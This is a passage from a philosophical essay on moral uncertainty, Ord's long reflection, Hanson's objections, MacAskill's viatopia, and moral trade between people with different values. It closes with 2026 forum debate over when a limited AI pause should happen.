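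But her result applies only to her. If her neighbour reflects equally well and reaches the opposite verdict, a realist will say that one of them is mistaken, while this antirealist may say that neither is. A long public inquiry could then teach everyone their own values perfectly and still leave them disagreeing more than before.

She may also be unsure how to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill pointed out that a person who reflects has to decide how much weight to give first impressions, how much to prefer simple theories, and how far from her present self she is willing to go. If these choices are up to her, different choices may lead to different values, and no further fact settles which to make.

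Another problem for noncognitivists is that disapproval can be strong or weak, but moral uncertainty seems to involve both how confident a person is that an act is wrong and how wrong it would be. A person may be certain that queue-jumping is slightly wrong and think there is a small chance that eating meat is terribly wrong. A noncognitivist who wants to use expected choiceworthiness has to explain which feature of an attitude corresponds to credence and which to stakes.

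### The long reflection

Toby Ord made the most ambitious proposal for delay in *The Precipice* (2020). He thought that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It should then spend a long time working out what it wants, a period he called the long reflection, before doing anything that would fix large parts of its future. His examples of decisions to postpone included changing human biology, and he would presumably also postpone filling the world with contented workers. Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more, and other supporters have suggested thousands or even millions of years.

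*For A Deep Reflection*, a Substack essay supporting a similar proposal, considers what would have happened if past societies had settled space without stopping to think. A slave-owning society, for example, might have spread slavery beyond Earth. The essay also argues that careful planning could prevent competition from destroying most of what is valuable.

Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objected that irreversible change is ordinary. People's small choices about where to live, whom to marry and what to teach their children influence one another, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Ord hoped a few binding international rules would be enough to protect humanity from catastrophe. But Hanson thought preventing all large changes for centuries would need far more power than preventing nuclear wars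 or pandemics, and that anything with that much power would be a world government.

He also doubted that the reflection would end. People born into a static world of debate might come to think it ideal, and if ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going. Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already asked why people capable of a joint philosophical project lasting ten thousand years would ever want to stop.

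This is a serious objection to waiting. Permanent reflection would itself be a form of lock-in. In the earlier example, if there is an even chance that the delay never ends, delay at 80 per cent accuracy does no better than immediate prevention, even if waiting forever loses no more value than waiting for a while.

Hanson's objection is weaker against a more selective delay. A society could forbid the mass copying of edited minds without restricting music, marriage or prices. It would still change, perhaps irreversibly, but it would have postponed the decision most likely to settle everything else. Ord's text supports this reading, since he mainly asked people to be confident before each bold step. However, values would continue to drift during the reflection. One reader of Hanson's post feared that the long debate would favor the ideas that spread best, whether or not they were true.

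Some versions of the proposal would increase people's cognitive ability so that they could reflect better. But whether to redesign human minds is one of the questions Ord wanted to postpone. An employer could also say that he has already improved his workers' concentration, but they would be able to use it to study ethics for eighteen hours a day only if he wanted them to.

### Keeping a temporary halt temporary

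In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses risks locking in errors that people cannot yet see. Evan Williams had earlier given the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery and prevented later amendments on the subject. Congress wanted to avoid a civil war, but Williams thought that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

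He recommended that laws expire unless people who have lived under them vote to renew them. This rule would answer part of Hanson's objection, because a small group that wanted to continue the reflection would have to win a vote rather than just block one. But if most people had grown to love the static world, they might renew the halt every time.

*Why Viatopia is Important*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes MacAskill's suggestion that a global constitutional convention might repeatedly extend itself as people discovered more questions to consider. This makes a long delay easier to begin, since nobody has to agree to ten thousand years in advance, but it could also make a short delay permanent without anybody choosing that.

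MacAskill has since broadened the idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes that humanity aim for a state from which it can reach a very good future, even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. He compared this to lost travellers climbing a hill to look around. A society in this state would be rich and peaceful, with a low risk of catastrophe, and would help better arguments win. The long reflection is one form this might take. MacAskill opposed designing a perfect society now, because earlier utopias look appalling today, but he also thought that solving the most urgent problems one by one was not enough.

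His proposal does not require halting all change, and people with different values could support most of it. Supporters and opponents of the contented workers' world would both find wealth, peace and knowledge useful. But some of his goals favor one side. An employer who wanted workers to think only of their tasks would not encourage them to reflect on their values.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

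The woman in the example assumed that people who delayed would have an 80 per cent chance of choosing rightly. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, gives reasons to doubt such a high figure. In *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Moorhouse concluded that it was unlikely that most people with power would eventually agree on the correct moral view and want to act on it.

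People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once people have plenty of them. A person who wants as much pleasure as possible and a person who wants as many desires satisfied as possible both support hospitals now. With enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people have almost no desires, and the second would think this a waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill compared such people to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but will be far apart after a hundred miles.

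They thought that agreement would be more likely if moral realism is true, but that people might not act on it. Most people might find the true morality alien and prefer not to hear about it. They gave the example of a man who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would no longer think his partner deserved a birthday present more than a stranger did. He will probably buy the present anyway. If antirealism is true, people will be more willing to follow the results of their own reflection, but there is little reason to expect different people's results to match.

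Some readers may conclude that they should seek power for themselves, since nobody else will share their final values. Moorhouse and MacAskill replied that a person's efforts would probably achieve more if agreement is possible than if it isn't. If agreement is impossible, someone who increased her share of the world's power a hundredfold would still have almost none. If it is possible, she can help everyone reach a future that is also good by her standards, so she should mostly act as if it is. This reply depends on measuring the value of futures with and without the possibility of agreement on the same scale, which brings back the problem of comparing stakes. But it shows that doubt about agreement isn't enough to justify seeking power.

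### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make exchanges that each thinks will improve the world. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie promises to stop littering. On a larger scale, people who want a pleasant version of ordinary human life might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians, which could give each group nearly everything it wanted.

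This would suit people who think the contented workers' world is worthless but harmless, because they could let it exist far away, but not people who value it at −100, because distance wouldn't make it any less bad. They might prefer a bargain that changes the workers' lives. Forethought's essay suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both. Similarly, employers might give every worker one free hour in twenty-four and the desire to enjoy it. They would lose about 4 per cent of the working time, and every life would contain some idle thought.

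A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible may refuse even that, because an extra 4 per cent of a universe could hold an enormous number of happy lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill thought trade would achieve least between people who always want more and disagree about what to make. Trade also works badly if only a few people hold power, because there may then be nobody to bargain for the correct view.

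Bargaining can also do harm. Somebody who didn't care about suffering could threaten to create miserable minds unless those who did care gave him what he wanted. Even if he carried out only a few threats, they could outweigh much of the good that trade had done, on views that give suffering more weight than happiness. Considerations like these left MacAskill a little more hopeful than he had been in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He had then expected the future, if humanity survives, to achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value, and he now put the figure at 5 to 10 per cent.

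### Replies from 2026

In April 2026, a reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* questioned the aim of reaching a nearly perfect future. The reader argued that if people will probably miss so small a target, they should focus on making society reliably better and accept that it may never be the best. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus had noted that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Moorhouse agreed that it could be wrong to gamble everything on a small chance of a great future, even if the gamble had the highest expected value. He hoped that the two approaches would mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing a few people from gaining all the power.

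The approaches may well differ on the contented worker. A government that improved its citizens' lives step by step could make work a little more enjoyable and the wish for free time a little weaker each year, and everyone would report being happier each time. Someone who considered all the changes together would at least ask where they were leading.

Other participants argued about when to pause AI development if only a limited pause is possible. One wanted to wait a couple of years, because more capable systems could then help solve the problems the pause was meant to address. Another replied that AI might improve faster at science and persuasion than at philosophy, where nobody can check answers quickly. By the time of the pause, AI might be very good at convincing people but no better than they are at working out what is right, so they would have more help but be less likely to choose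 well.
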